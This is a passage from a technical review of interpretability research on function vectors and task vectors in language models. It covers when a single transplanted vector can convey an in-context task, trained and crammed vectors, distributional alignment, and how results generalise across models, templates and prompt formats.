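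Adding the function vector at the middle layer, instead of the standard layer a third of the way up the model, improved average performance on the style tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. Both changes reduced performance on the word tasks. The function vector therefore contains some information about style that goes unused when it is added at the standard layer.

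### Does the instruction have to stay the same?

The contrast between three antonyms and three different operations suggests the hypothesis that one vector is enough when the same instruction applies at every token, but fails when the instruction changes along the output. The two kinds of task have answers of similar length and can begin with the same operation, so they are closer to a controlled comparison than the Alpaca examples are.

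The function vector for positive reviews shows that a constant instruction isn't enough by itself. Sorting a list, one of Qwen's failures, also follows one instruction throughout, but the model has to compare the remaining items before it writes each word. At best, the hypothesis describes what a vector can convey when each step is easy for the model.

Nor does a changing instruction rule out a single vector in principle. Suppose researchers insert a vector *v* before the output begins. The model's choice of token *t* then depends on the vector, the input *x* and the tokens it has already written:

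$$y_t = g(v,\, x,\, y_{<t})$$

The last term is different at every step. A vector could encode "first the antonym, then the company", and the model could tell from the commas which part comes next. The experiments indicate that the vectors at the colon don't work this way in the models tested, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters. In a few-shot prompt, the vector doesn't have to encode the whole sequence, because the model can attend to the demonstrations when it reaches each comma. Li and colleagues suggest that models may form a usable representation of each part of a task only when they are about to do it.

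It can also be unclear whether an instruction changes. Reversing "donut, sad, who" takes a different word from the list each time, but the rule "write the word before the one you just wrote" stays the same after the first word. One could also describe the JSON task as a single instruction to fill in a form. A more useful criterion is whether a short instruction and the text so far are enough to determine the next step. They are enough for the reversed list, but not for the car record unless the vector also stores the three keys and their order.

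This points to a confound in both the JSON and the mixed tasks, because their sequences are arbitrary. A model has probably seen few texts that list colour, city and model in that order, or that put a company name after an antonym. It has to learn the sequence from the demonstrations, and the earlier results on invented categories suggest that a compact vector may not form for a new rule even when the answer is one word. The unfamiliar sequence, rather than the change of instruction, could therefore have caused the failures.

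A familiar sequence of different operations would distinguish the two. Giving a verb's past tense and past participle, as in "go → went, gone" and "sing → sang, sung", requires two operations in a fixed order that models know from grammar tables. If the colon's vector produced both forms, a change of instruction would not be the obstacle. If it produced only "went", researchers would still need to check that "went" in the text wasn't enough to suggest "gone" without any vector.

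## Does a failed transplant show that no such vector exists?

A transplant tests one vector, at one layer and position, in one kind of prompt. If it fails, a different vector might still work. On "add *k*", for example, Hu and colleagues raised the score from 31% to 85% only by summing a different set of 33 heads.

### Four reasons for failure

The table gives four possible reasons why a model performs a task well with demonstrations but badly with a vector, and a test for each.

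| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never gathers the task in one place | Copy hidden states from several tokens or layers together | The group works, but no single state does |
| Extraction adds noise or misses important heads | Choose the heads differently or average over more prompts | The new vector works at the same layer and position |
| The vector goes in at the wrong layer, position or strength | Insert the same vector elsewhere or multiply it by a constant | It works in another setting |
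| The zero-shot prompt lacks something that later layers need | Insert the same vector into a prompt with the right format but no usable rule | It works there |

If we copy several states together, we have to limit their number, because copying every state would rebuild the few-shot prompt. The car records task, where each key and value needed its own sub-task vector, may be one that the model never gathers into a single state. Counting the fruits in a short list may be another. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not condense the counting process into a single state, or that it does but inserting the state doesn't restart the process. Their experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

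Finding information about the task in a hidden state doesn't settle the question either, because a state can contain this information without being able to make the model perform the task. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise which of 14 tasks a prompt contained, using only the hidden state of a formatting token such as "Q" or a colon. After one complete demonstration, the classifiers were almost always right, whichever of these tokens they used. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks may have helped, but accuracy stayed high for a subset of tasks with the same vocabulary. Yet on most tasks, only the state at the colon just before the answer worked as a task vector.

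A vector can also work when the right answer can't be decoded from the model's hidden states. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors were average differences between hidden states with and without demonstrations. Nadaf also decoded the hidden states of zero-shot prompts at every layer, as if each were the final one, and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although this decoding failed at every layer. The opposite happened in only three. However, Nadaf set a low bar by counting a vector as working if accuracy exceeded 10%. Every prompt also named the task in words, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors had to supply less information than one added to "dark →".

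Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, in models with 32 or 42 layers. Many other experiments insert vectors at later layers and could miss vectors that work only in early ones. Li and colleagues tested only every third layer in the two smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest, so they could also have missed a narrow range of layers that works for counting.

A wide search can find a setting that scores well by luck. Nadaf tried at least eight strengths at each layer and reported the best accuracy. With 32 layers, that gives at least 256 settings, so researchers should choose the setting on one set of queries and report accuracy on another. A wide search that still fails is more informative. Nadaf's vectors for capitalising a word reached 41% to 87% in Llama and Gemma but only 3% to 9% in Mistral, and a poor choice of layer or strength is unlikely to explain that gap.

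Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts partly test whether the zero-shot prompt lacks something. On their 34 further tasks, GPT-J's vectors did much better in shuffled prompts than in zero-shot ones. But shuffled demonstrations can raise accuracy by themselves, and the shuffled score without the vector is missing.

Shuffling isn't suitable for tasks with invented categories, because later layers may have to copy a label from the correct demonstrations. Researchers could keep those demonstrations in the prompt but stop the final token from attending to them until the layer where they insert the vector. A second run without the vector would show how much the demonstrations contribute on their own.

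### A vector has room for far more than a task

Limited storage capacity can't explain the failures. Specifying a cipher that rearranges the alphabet takes only $\log_2(26!) \approx 88.4$ bits. A hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 coordinates, so storing one bit in every 46th coordinate would be enough.

Experiments on "cramming" show how much text a model can read from one vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained one input vector per text so that an unmodified language model would reproduce the text from it. The longest texts had 1,568 tokens. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that a model with 99% accuracy per token can still fail completely to reproduce a text, because one early mistake derails everything after it. They therefore added the text one token at a time and continued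 only while the model could reproduce everything added so far. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average.

Some of that text would have been predictable without the vector. To correct for this, the researchers measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text:

$$C = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}$$

The average was 4,391 bits, enough for about fifty secret codes.

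A function vector might still be unable to convey fifty codes, because it enters partway through the model and only the later layers can process it. A crammed vector enters at the input, so every layer can process it. The amount a vector can convey depends on the layers that process it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and found that the more layers they kept, the more text the models could reproduce.

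Reproducing a text is also different from using it. When Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector in front of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell, even when the prompt also contained the original text. When the model had to generate its answers, it lost almost all its ability to answer correctly. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored performance. They conclude that a model can reproduce a text perfectly through "brittle steering", without the vector holding information the model can use flexibly.

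Ten antonym pairs are much shorter than the 1,438 tokens in Cramming, so a trained vector could presumably make a model write out ten demonstrations and then answer the query from them. The vector would contain the task, but the model would still be learning it from text. To rule this out, a test has to require the model to answer immediately.

To apply the secret code immediately, later layers must find the entry for the query letter. This takes surprisingly little machinery. Give each of the 26 letters five positions in the vector, which is enough to name its replacement, since five bits can distinguish 32 symbols. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the query is letter *i* and 0 otherwise, and let $s_{ib}$ be bit *b* of that letter's replacement. A multilayer perceptron can then compute

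$$\text{bit } b \text{ of the answer} = \sum_{i=1}^{26} \max(0,\; q_i + s_{ib} - 1)$$

Each term is 1 only if *i* is the query letter and the stored bit is 1, so the sum returns the right bit. The table takes 26 × 5 = 130 units, a small part of one layer in a large model. A transformer could therefore use such a vector if training had produced these units.

Yang and colleagues' results with small transformers support this. Adding an auxiliary loss made transplants work without changing the architecture, so neither storage nor the architecture had been the obstacle. The rank-one argument of Dong and colleagues likewise concerns what a model can do with a vector, not how much the vector can hold.

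### Training a vector directly

The most direct way to find out whether any vector would work is to search for one. Researchers can keep the model's weights fixed, add a vector *v* at a chosen layer and position, and adjust *v* by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. If *A*(*v*) is accuracy on new queries, then

$$\max_v A(v) \;\ge\; A(v_{\text{trained}})$$

If a trained vector scores 90%, the best possible vector scores at least 90% on those queries. But if training reaches only 40%, a better vector may still exist, because gradient descent can get stuck or generalise badly. Repeated failures from different starting points, with plenty of training data, would be good evidence that no better vector exists, but not proof.

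Yang et al. ran this search on seven tasks. Three were familiar word tasks: naming capital cities, giving antonyms and writing a word's first letter in upper case. The other four were classification tasks, which involved labelling a film review's sentiment, identifying the type of answer a question needs, and two versions of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B with one vector added at layer 16 of 32.

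| Vector | At the last token | At the fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from a few-shot prompt | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| Function vector | 37.3% | 2.7% |
| Trained vector | 83.5% | 78.4% |

Eight demonstrations gave slightly under 80%. So some vector at this layer works about as well as demonstrations, and the extracted vectors fall well short of it. The zero-shot prompts can't be missing anything essential either, since the trained vector succeeds in them. But the middle layer may not suit the extracted vectors, so part of the gap could come from inserting them there.

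This is even clearer at the fourth token, where a vector trained for that position gets most answers right, although testing only extracted vectors would suggest that the position is useless. Trained vectors also have some effect in late layers, where extracted ones do almost nothing.

Yang et al. also tested a task that combines translation with a change of gender, as in "actor → actrice". They trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones, then added them. The sum did substantially better than demonstrations on the combined task, although neither vector had been trained on it. So at least one two-step task has a single usable vector that demonstrations alone would not have revealed.

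They did not train vectors for tasks that mix two directions, such as switching the case of a letter, or for structured outputs like the car records. Case switching would be a good first test, because it is the clearest failure for extracted vectors. Training would have to leave out some letters, because a trained vector might simply store the answers, which take at most 52 × log₂ 52 ≈ 296 bits for all 52 upper- and lower-case letters. If the vector also switched the letters left out, in both directions, then a single vector could carry the rule, and the rank-one argument would be wrong about this task.

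### Does the model form the trained vector itself?

A trained vector can succeed even if the model never forms anything like it. Gradient descent uses the correct answers to many queries, so it can put information into the vector that the model doesn't extract from a handful of demonstrations. For a labelling rule such as "0 means favourable", training could encode the link between label and meaning in the vector. Success would show that later layers can use such a vector, but not that attention heads ever produce one.

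Trained vectors may also convey less than their scores suggest. Yang et al. took a vector trained on one of two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the other task and on the five datasets outside that task family. It scored at most 1.3% on those five datasets and 46.2% on the other judging task, which has the same labels, "true" and "false". Yang et al. conclude that transfer depends on shared labels. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so the 46.2% is no evidence that the vector conveyed how to judge the sentences.

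A trained vector may do the same job as the model's own vector while pointing in a different direction, so comparing it with an extracted vector isn't a reliable test. Nadaf cites earlier work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors with the same effect on a model's behaviour. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good crammed vectors for the same text could also be nearly perpendicular. Yang et al. got similar vectors when they trained five times on the same task, but this only shows that their training procedure is consistent.

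A better test would be to run the few-shot prompt, remove the part of the last token's hidden state that lies along the trained vector, and measure accuracy. If accuracy fell much further than after a change of the same size in a random direction, the model would probably be using the trained vector's direction when it learns from demonstrations. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would have some other way to perform the task. The test should also include other tasks with the same labels, because removing a direction that promotes "positive" and "negative" would harm any task that uses them.

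Hu et al. and Saglam et al. trained only the weights on the attention heads' outputs, which is a useful compromise. The vector then has to be a combination of outputs the heads produce, although the choice of weights can still add information about the task.

### Matching the predictions of a few-shot prompt

Accuracy alone may not show whether a vector does what the demonstrations did. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a paper from May 2026, proposes comparing the model's probabilities instead. For demonstrations *Z* and an extraction method *f*, the criterion is

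$$d_{\text{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{ICL}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, so a low value means that the model makes nearly the same predictions with the vector as with the demonstrations, including the same mistakes. The criterion can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Across four classification datasets, two models and four extraction methods, lower values correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6.

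For classification, the researchers compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so they can't detect when a vector fails to make the model answer with a label at all. Getting the model to answer with a label is often a large part of what demonstrations do.

The researchers then designed a method to lower the divergence. It adds *Wh* to the final hidden state *h* of the zero-shot prompt, where *Wh* is a prediction of how demonstrations would have changed *h*. They fit the matrix *W* on 256 unlabelled queries. The next table gives average accuracy over eight classification datasets, on topics such as news, sentiment and hate speech, with up to 30 demonstrations.

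| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | Best earlier method | Matrix method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 61.5% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.0% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

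The 9.2% improvement given in the abstract is for Llama 2 13B and is the largest of the five gains. The other four range from about 3 to 8 points. One rival method also did better on both Llama 2 models when the researchers tuned it as its inventors had intended.

These gains are only weak evidence about whether a single vector is enough, because *Wh* is different for every query. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also tested a fixed vector, the average change that demonstrations make to *h*. It scored 55.7%, below the zero-shot score, and they conclude that the vector must depend on the query.

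That conclusion applies only to the final layer, where they add the vector. If $u_c$ is the vector that the model uses to score label *c*, then adding a fixed *v* there gives

$$u_c \cdot (h + v) = u_c \cdot h + u_c \cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every query, so a fixed vector can only raise or lower each label's score by a constant amount. It might correct a general bias towards "negative", but it can't change how the model judges one review compared with another. A function vector is added much earlier, so later layers can make its effect depend on the query. Even at the final layer, a fixed vector can do better than 55.7%, since a vector of zeros would get 63.5%.

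The paper also tests regression, where the model must write a number. On linear functions of six inputs, the mean squared error was 5.13 with the matrix method, 5.23 with a function vector and 3.97 with demonstrations. Always answering zero would give an expected error of 6, because the weights and inputs come from standard normal distributions. The matrix method and the function vector were only slightly better than that. On the second task, which uses small random neural networks, always answering zero would give an expected error of 3. The matrix method had an error of 3.45 and even demonstrations had 3.33, so this task can't show whether a vector conveys the function.

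The researchers say their experiments mainly cover short outputs, such as one-token labels and single numbers. They also give preliminary results for longer outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, using four versions of the method. The table shows the best version for each task, with recovery calculated from the scores.

| Task and measure | Zero-shot | Best version | Demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
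| English-to-French translation (BLEU) | 28.4 | 30.5 | 35.7 | 0.29 |
| Summarising news (ROUGE-1) | 22.9 | 26.0 | 36.1 | 0.24 |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 22.3% | 28.6% | 49.7% | 0.23 |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with a reference text. For mathematics, the best version adds a new vector before every token. Adding one only before the first token lowered accuracy to 20.4%. So even a vector that changes with each query and step closes only about a quarter of the gap on these tasks.

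### Vectors that pass the usual checks but do another task

A successful transplant can also be misleading. An informal 2026 experiment used Llama-3.2-3B on the task of moving a month forward by *k*. With *k* = 3, the demonstrations might be "March → June" and "November → February". The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to make a function vector for each *k* from 0 to 11. They then repeated this with demonstrations whose inputs came from only nine, six or four months.

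All the vectors passed three common checks. First, the model could do the task from the demonstrations. Second, vectors built from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Third, inserting the vectors improved accuracy. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is right only for *k* = 0, so its accuracy averages 8%. Even the worst set of vectors raised this to 26%.

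The experimenters discovered the problem when they looked at the model's answers. Many vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of *k*. They measured this as the share of answers that were correct minus the share that named a neighbouring month, leaving out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the two are hard to tell apart. A margin of +1 means the model always gives the correct answer, and −1 means it always names a neighbouring month.

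| Input months in the demonstrations | Different input months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The failure was hard to see in average accuracy because a few shifts were easy. A set of vectors that got only the shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right would score 3/12, or 25%, and the worst set scored almost exactly that. The few-shot check was also misleading, because all four sets with a negative margin scored higher on it than the two with a positive margin.

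This may be because most of each vector does not depend on *k*. The experimenters found that one component shared by all twelve shifts made up 80% to 95% of the vectors, and the value of *k* added only a small correction. The shared component may mean something like "answer with a nearby month". Similarly, most of the selected heads in Hu and colleagues' addition task seemed to convey only that the answer should be a number. If prompts with few months weaken the correction, the shared component would determine the answer.

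The divergence criterion would probably have detected this, because for *k* = 5 the demonstrations and the vector lead to different months. But it wouldn't have shown which task the vector was performing. To determine that, researchers have to name a likely rival task and count how often the answers fit it.

The results also narrow down why the vectors failed. The model applied the rule correctly from demonstrations, even to months that were not among them, so it had learned the task. None of the 672 combinations of layer, strength and vector gave a positive margin, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to be the cause. The twelve-month vectors had some success with the same zero-shot prompt, so the prompt wasn't missing anything essential. Either the extraction missed heads that carry *k* when the prompts contain few months, or the model doesn't gather *k* in one place in such prompts.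 Training the head weights on these prompts could show which explanation is right. The experiment covered only one model and one family of tasks.

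## How far do the results generalise across models, prompts and test sets?

The two papers that introduced these vectors make general claims of different strengths. Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors are a general mechanism covering many types of function. They found working vectors in every model they tried, but say the vectors aren't yet a complete account of ICL. Hendel and colleagues write in their abstract that the functions a model learns in context "often have a very simple structure". In their conclusion, they omit "often" and describe ICL as compressing the demonstrations into a single task vector. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they studied relatively simple tasks with one-token answers, and that more complex cases may need more than one vector.

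The version with "often" is about how common such tasks are, so its truth depends on which tasks one counts. Without "often", the claim is about how in-context learning works and needs further evidence. A successful transplant shows that the vector is enough when the prompt has no demonstrations, but not that the model relies on it when demonstrations are present. Disabling the function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy in Pythia 6.9B, which is some evidence that the model does rely on it. But Llama-3-8B-instruct still got 43% of "add *k*" problems right after Hu and colleagues removed the information about *k* from its three main heads. A model could therefore have a function vector for nearly every simple task and still do part of its in-context learning another way.

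### How researchers chose the tasks

There is no complete list of the tasks a model can learn in context, so researchers can't draw a random sample from it. Todd and colleagues put together over 40 tasks themselves, most of which turn one word or name into another. For the antonym and synonym tasks, they kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. They also removed cognates from the translation lists, which left 4,705 English-French pairs. These choices keep the scoring simple, but their set has no tasks that call for a full sentence, a table or a worked solution.

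They then dropped the tasks that a model did poorly on with demonstrations. For GPT-J, they report few-shot results on 52 tasks and function-vector results on 40. One of the dropped tasks was picking the alphabetically first word from a list, which neither GPT-J nor Llama 2 13B could do better than chance. It would have been a useful test because the rule is familiar but often takes several demonstrations to identify.

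Dropping these tasks was reasonable, since a vector can't convey a rule the model hasn't learned. But it means the results only support the claim that if GPT-J can learn one of the tasks from ten demonstrations, a function vector will often convey it. They don't measure what share of all tasks has a function vector.

The choice of heads may also favour typical tasks. Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's heads on the remaining 18 abstractive tasks and tested the vectors on the same 18. The results for extractive tasks do not have this bias, because those tasks were not used in the ranking.

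Todd and colleagues' reply to concerns about filtering out the queries that the model got wrong is that GPT-J's results hardly changed without the filter. How much this reassures us depends on the task. Let *a* be the few-shot accuracy, *p* the vector's accuracy on the queries that the filter keeps, and *q* its accuracy on the queries that the filter removes. Then

$$\text{unfiltered accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

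With *a* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the unfiltered accuracy must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever *q* is. Removing the filter therefore could not have made much difference on tasks that the model does well. The reply is stronger for tasks with low few-shot accuracy, but it addresses only the choice of queries, not the choice of tasks.

Function vectors did much worse on Tikhonov and colleagues' broader set of 3,096 tasks, so the success rate seems to depend heavily on how the tasks are chosen.

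### Thirty-six models and eleven tasks

One of the original papers tested five models and the other seven. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 word-pair tasks and tried the vectors at every layer. For task vectors, they varied only the layer. For function vectors, they ran one test close to the original settings and another in which they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64.

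The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached each level of accuracy, measured as the best accuracy with the vector divided by the model's accuracy with five demonstrations.

| Method | At least 50% of five-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
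| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The last column is a strict standard because a vector that worked exactly as well as demonstrations would score slightly below them about half the time by chance. The 90% column allows for some noise, but even by that measure the full search succeeded in only about half of the pairs.

Unlike recovery, this ratio doesn't subtract zero-shot accuracy. A model that scores 10% zero-shot, 40% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations has a ratio of 0.5 but a recovery of 0.43. For the same reason, the table can't show how often a vector failed to raise accuracy or lowered it. Da Silva and colleagues report that some models didn't respond to the vectors at any layer, but they give no overall count. They write in the abstract that many models didn't improve and some got worse, but that statement also covers DoLa, a different method that compares a model's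 layers to make its answers more factual. On a test of truthful answers, for instance, DoLa lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 0.44 to 0.39.

Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf found that average accuracy with the vector fell below zero-shot accuracy in at most 1% of cases, and the average gain was between 25 and 41 percentage points. But these results are from the best layer and strength for each vector, which makes a loss unlikely, and an average can hide individual queries that the vector made worse.

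Da Silva and colleagues' list of tasks is weighted towards translation. Eight of the 11 tasks are apparently translations, in both directions between English and four other languages, and the other three are antonyms, the past tense and capitals. The four translations out of English were the weakest group. If every model was tested on every task, they make up 36% of the model-task pairs. They could therefore account for all of the 24% of pairs that failed to reach half of five-shot accuracy in the full search, but not for all of the 53% that failed with default settings.

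The default test also used fewer heads than the original method for some models. It used 2 or 16 in models with up to 14 billion parameters, while Todd and colleagues used 50 for Llama 2 13B. The full search, by contrast, probably gives scores that are too high. In a model with 32 layers, it picks the best of 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 combinations using only 50 word pairs, and Da Silva and colleagues mention no separate set for choosing the winner. The failures that remain are more convincing because they occur despite this advantage.

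The search also produced evidence against the idea that a small set of heads carries every task in every model. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capitals vector had no effect until it summed the outputs of 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model. Translation out of English also worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. These vectors are still compact in the sense used here, because a sum of 512 outputs has the same number of dimensions as a single output.

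### Why similar models differ

Da Silva and colleagues found that none of the architectural features they examined, including the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary and the activation function, explained which models respond to task vectors. Training data may matter, but each model family used different data, so the researchers couldn't isolate its effect. Size may help, since all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters "worked decently" with task vectors.

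Further training to follow instructions raised average accuracy with function vectors, especially where the base model had done badly, but lowered it with task vectors. Nadaf also found higher accuracy after instruction training, by 21 points in Llama and 7 to 9 points in Mistral and Gemma.

The kind of task is a poor guide to whether a vector will work. Nadaf wrote down predictions before running the experiments. He expected the vectors for the past tense to reach 35% to 55%, but they reached 82% to 98%. He expected those for giving a word's first letter to reach at most 20%, because the task requires access to individual characters, but they reached 36% to 78%. Of the three character tasks, only reversing a word was about as hard as expected, at 3% to 39%.

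Results from a single model can be misleading. On the task of naming the category that a word belongs to, such as "fruit" for "apple", Nadaf's vector scored 8.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 90.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that no single vector can capture this task. Success followed the model's own ability more closely than the type of task. Nadaf's prompts name the task, so zero-shot accuracy measures whether the model can do it at all. The correlation between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with the vector was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model.

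The extraction method matters too, and neither method is always better. Task vectors did better than default function vectors in the large comparison. But in the month-shifting experiment in *The imposters among us*, hidden-state copies, unlike the head-based vectors, didn't convey the middle values of *k* even when the demonstrations used all twelve months.

### New templates and ordinary sentences

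Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" and inserted them into prompts with 20 other templates, such as "Input: … Output: …" or "x → y". Over the six main tasks, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. They describe this as similar to the result with the original template, though more variable, but the gain was only about two thirds as large. The standard deviation was 16.7 points, so some combinations of task and template did much worse than the average.

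They also inserted query words into ordinary sentences. The next table shows GPT-J's lowest and highest accuracy with the vector across these sentences, next to its accuracy on a bare query.

| Task | Sentences | Lowest | Highest | Bare query with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 5 | 46.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Capitalising | 5 | 76.1% | 97.8% | 70.5% |
| English to French | 5 | 19.0% | 51.2% | 44.7% |
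| Past tense | 5 | 16.1% | 67.2% | 19.7% |
| Plural | 5 | 36.0% | 82.9% | 47.0% |
| Country to capital | 3 | 56.7% | 72.4% | 83.2% |

Without the vector, GPT-J scored at most 2.7% on giving antonyms, French translations, past tenses and plurals. On naming a country's capital, it scored up to 23.2%, with the prompt "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit".

The sentences seem to work as well as the bare query, but they are scored more leniently, because the answer only has to appear within five tokens (ten for capitals). The five-token limit probably also explains some of the low scores. Four of the six tasks did worst on "When I think of x, I usually", where a natural continuation starts with "think of" and uses up two of the five tokens before the answer.

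The strongest evidence comes from adding the antonym vector to GPT-J on sentences that call for a synonym. The model completed "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct", and it produced the antonym in 52.7% of such sentences. So the vector doesn't depend on the layout of the original prompt, and it can override an explicit instruction in the text.

Nadaf's transfer test covers more models. Nadaf used eight wordings per task, each of which names the task, such as "antonym(X) =", and tested each vector on the seven wordings it did not come from. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 points for the best tasks, and the largest drop was 17.6 points, for English to Spanish.

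### The same concept in a different format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) changed the prompt more drastically. It presented seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. In a multiple-choice antonym prompt, the model might be given "spherical" with four options and have to answer "(b)", the letter for "flat". The paper tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

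Function vectors clustered by prompt format rather than by concept. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one question type, vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

At first sight this contradicts the success of Todd and colleagues' transplants. But cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and the part that identifies the concept may be small. Suppose that the vector for concept *c* in format *f* is the sum of two parts:

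$$v_{c,f} = u_f + w_c$$

Suppose also that all of these parts are perpendicular to one another, with squared length *U* for every format part and *W* for every concept part. The cosine similarities are then

$$\text{same format, different concepts} = \frac{U}{U+W}, \qquad \text{same concept, different formats} = \frac{W}{U+W}$$

The two add up to 1, so if the first is 0.9, the second is 0.1. Vectors from different formats would look nearly orthogonal even if their concept parts were identical. The month-shifting vectors had a similar make-up, consisting mostly of one shared component.

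Opiełka and colleagues read the result differently. They argue that a shared concept should show up in the cosine similarity, and that because it doesn't, the vectors must encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They also checked whether the format-specific part comes from a few specialised heads. Three heads ranked among the ten most influential in all three formats, but even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Each head's outputs could still share a small part across formats. Subtracting each format's average vector and comparing what is left would be a more direct test.

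Their patching experiment suggests that some information carries over between formats. They took head outputs from correct prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the most influential head from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. The 0.02 is hard to interpret without the corresponding effect within multiple-choice prompts, where perhaps no single head makes much difference.

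Nadaf's results also suggest that cosine similarity is a poor measure of what a vector does. Once the task was known, the similarity between vectors from different templates added almost nothing to predictions of how well they would transfer.

### What the format part does

However, the format part can do harm. Opiełka and colleagues inserted vectors into prompts that showed three examples of one concept, followed by two of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without a vector gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French word and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the token whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, and the increase in percentage points. It also includes concept vectors, which sum the outputs of the heads that best grouped the prompts by concept regardless of format.

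| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet". In each case the function vector made the model produce what would have come next in the original prompt, whether an English antonym, a French one, or an opening bracket before a letter.

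This explains why both sets of results can hold. In all of Todd and colleagues' templates, the right continuation is the answer word itself. Changing "Q:" to "Input:" doesn't change what the model has to do next, so the format part of the vector still fits. A multiple-choice prompt requires the model to compare the options and give a letter, and a vector that conveys this is of little use after an open question. Even when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer with the word instead of the letter, the function vectors still clustered by format, so choosing an antonym from a list is apparently a different task from producing one.

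Concept vectors carry over better than function vectors across prompt formats, but they can't replace them because they had little effect in zero-shot prompts. The two kinds of vector also come from almost entirely different heads, with at most four of the top 20 shared in any model. A concept vector seems to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, while a function vector can start a task that the prompt doesn't mention.

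The "salty" example probably overstates how well both kinds of vector work, since the researchers tuned the number of heads and the strength on antonym prompts. Across all seven concepts, function vectors usually gave larger gains when the formats matched, while concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains.

### Models that remain untested

Since the tests on GPT-J and Llama 2, researchers have tried vectors in newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (up to 14 billion). *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) studies antonyms, capitals and other one-word tasks in Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 2 32B, among other models.

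The transplant studies cited here cover models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the evidence that vectors fail on mixed directions and structured outputs comes from models with at most 27 billion. These failures may not persist in larger models, since the vector for putting the last word of a list into the past tense worked poorly in Llama 2 13B but well in Llama 2 70B.

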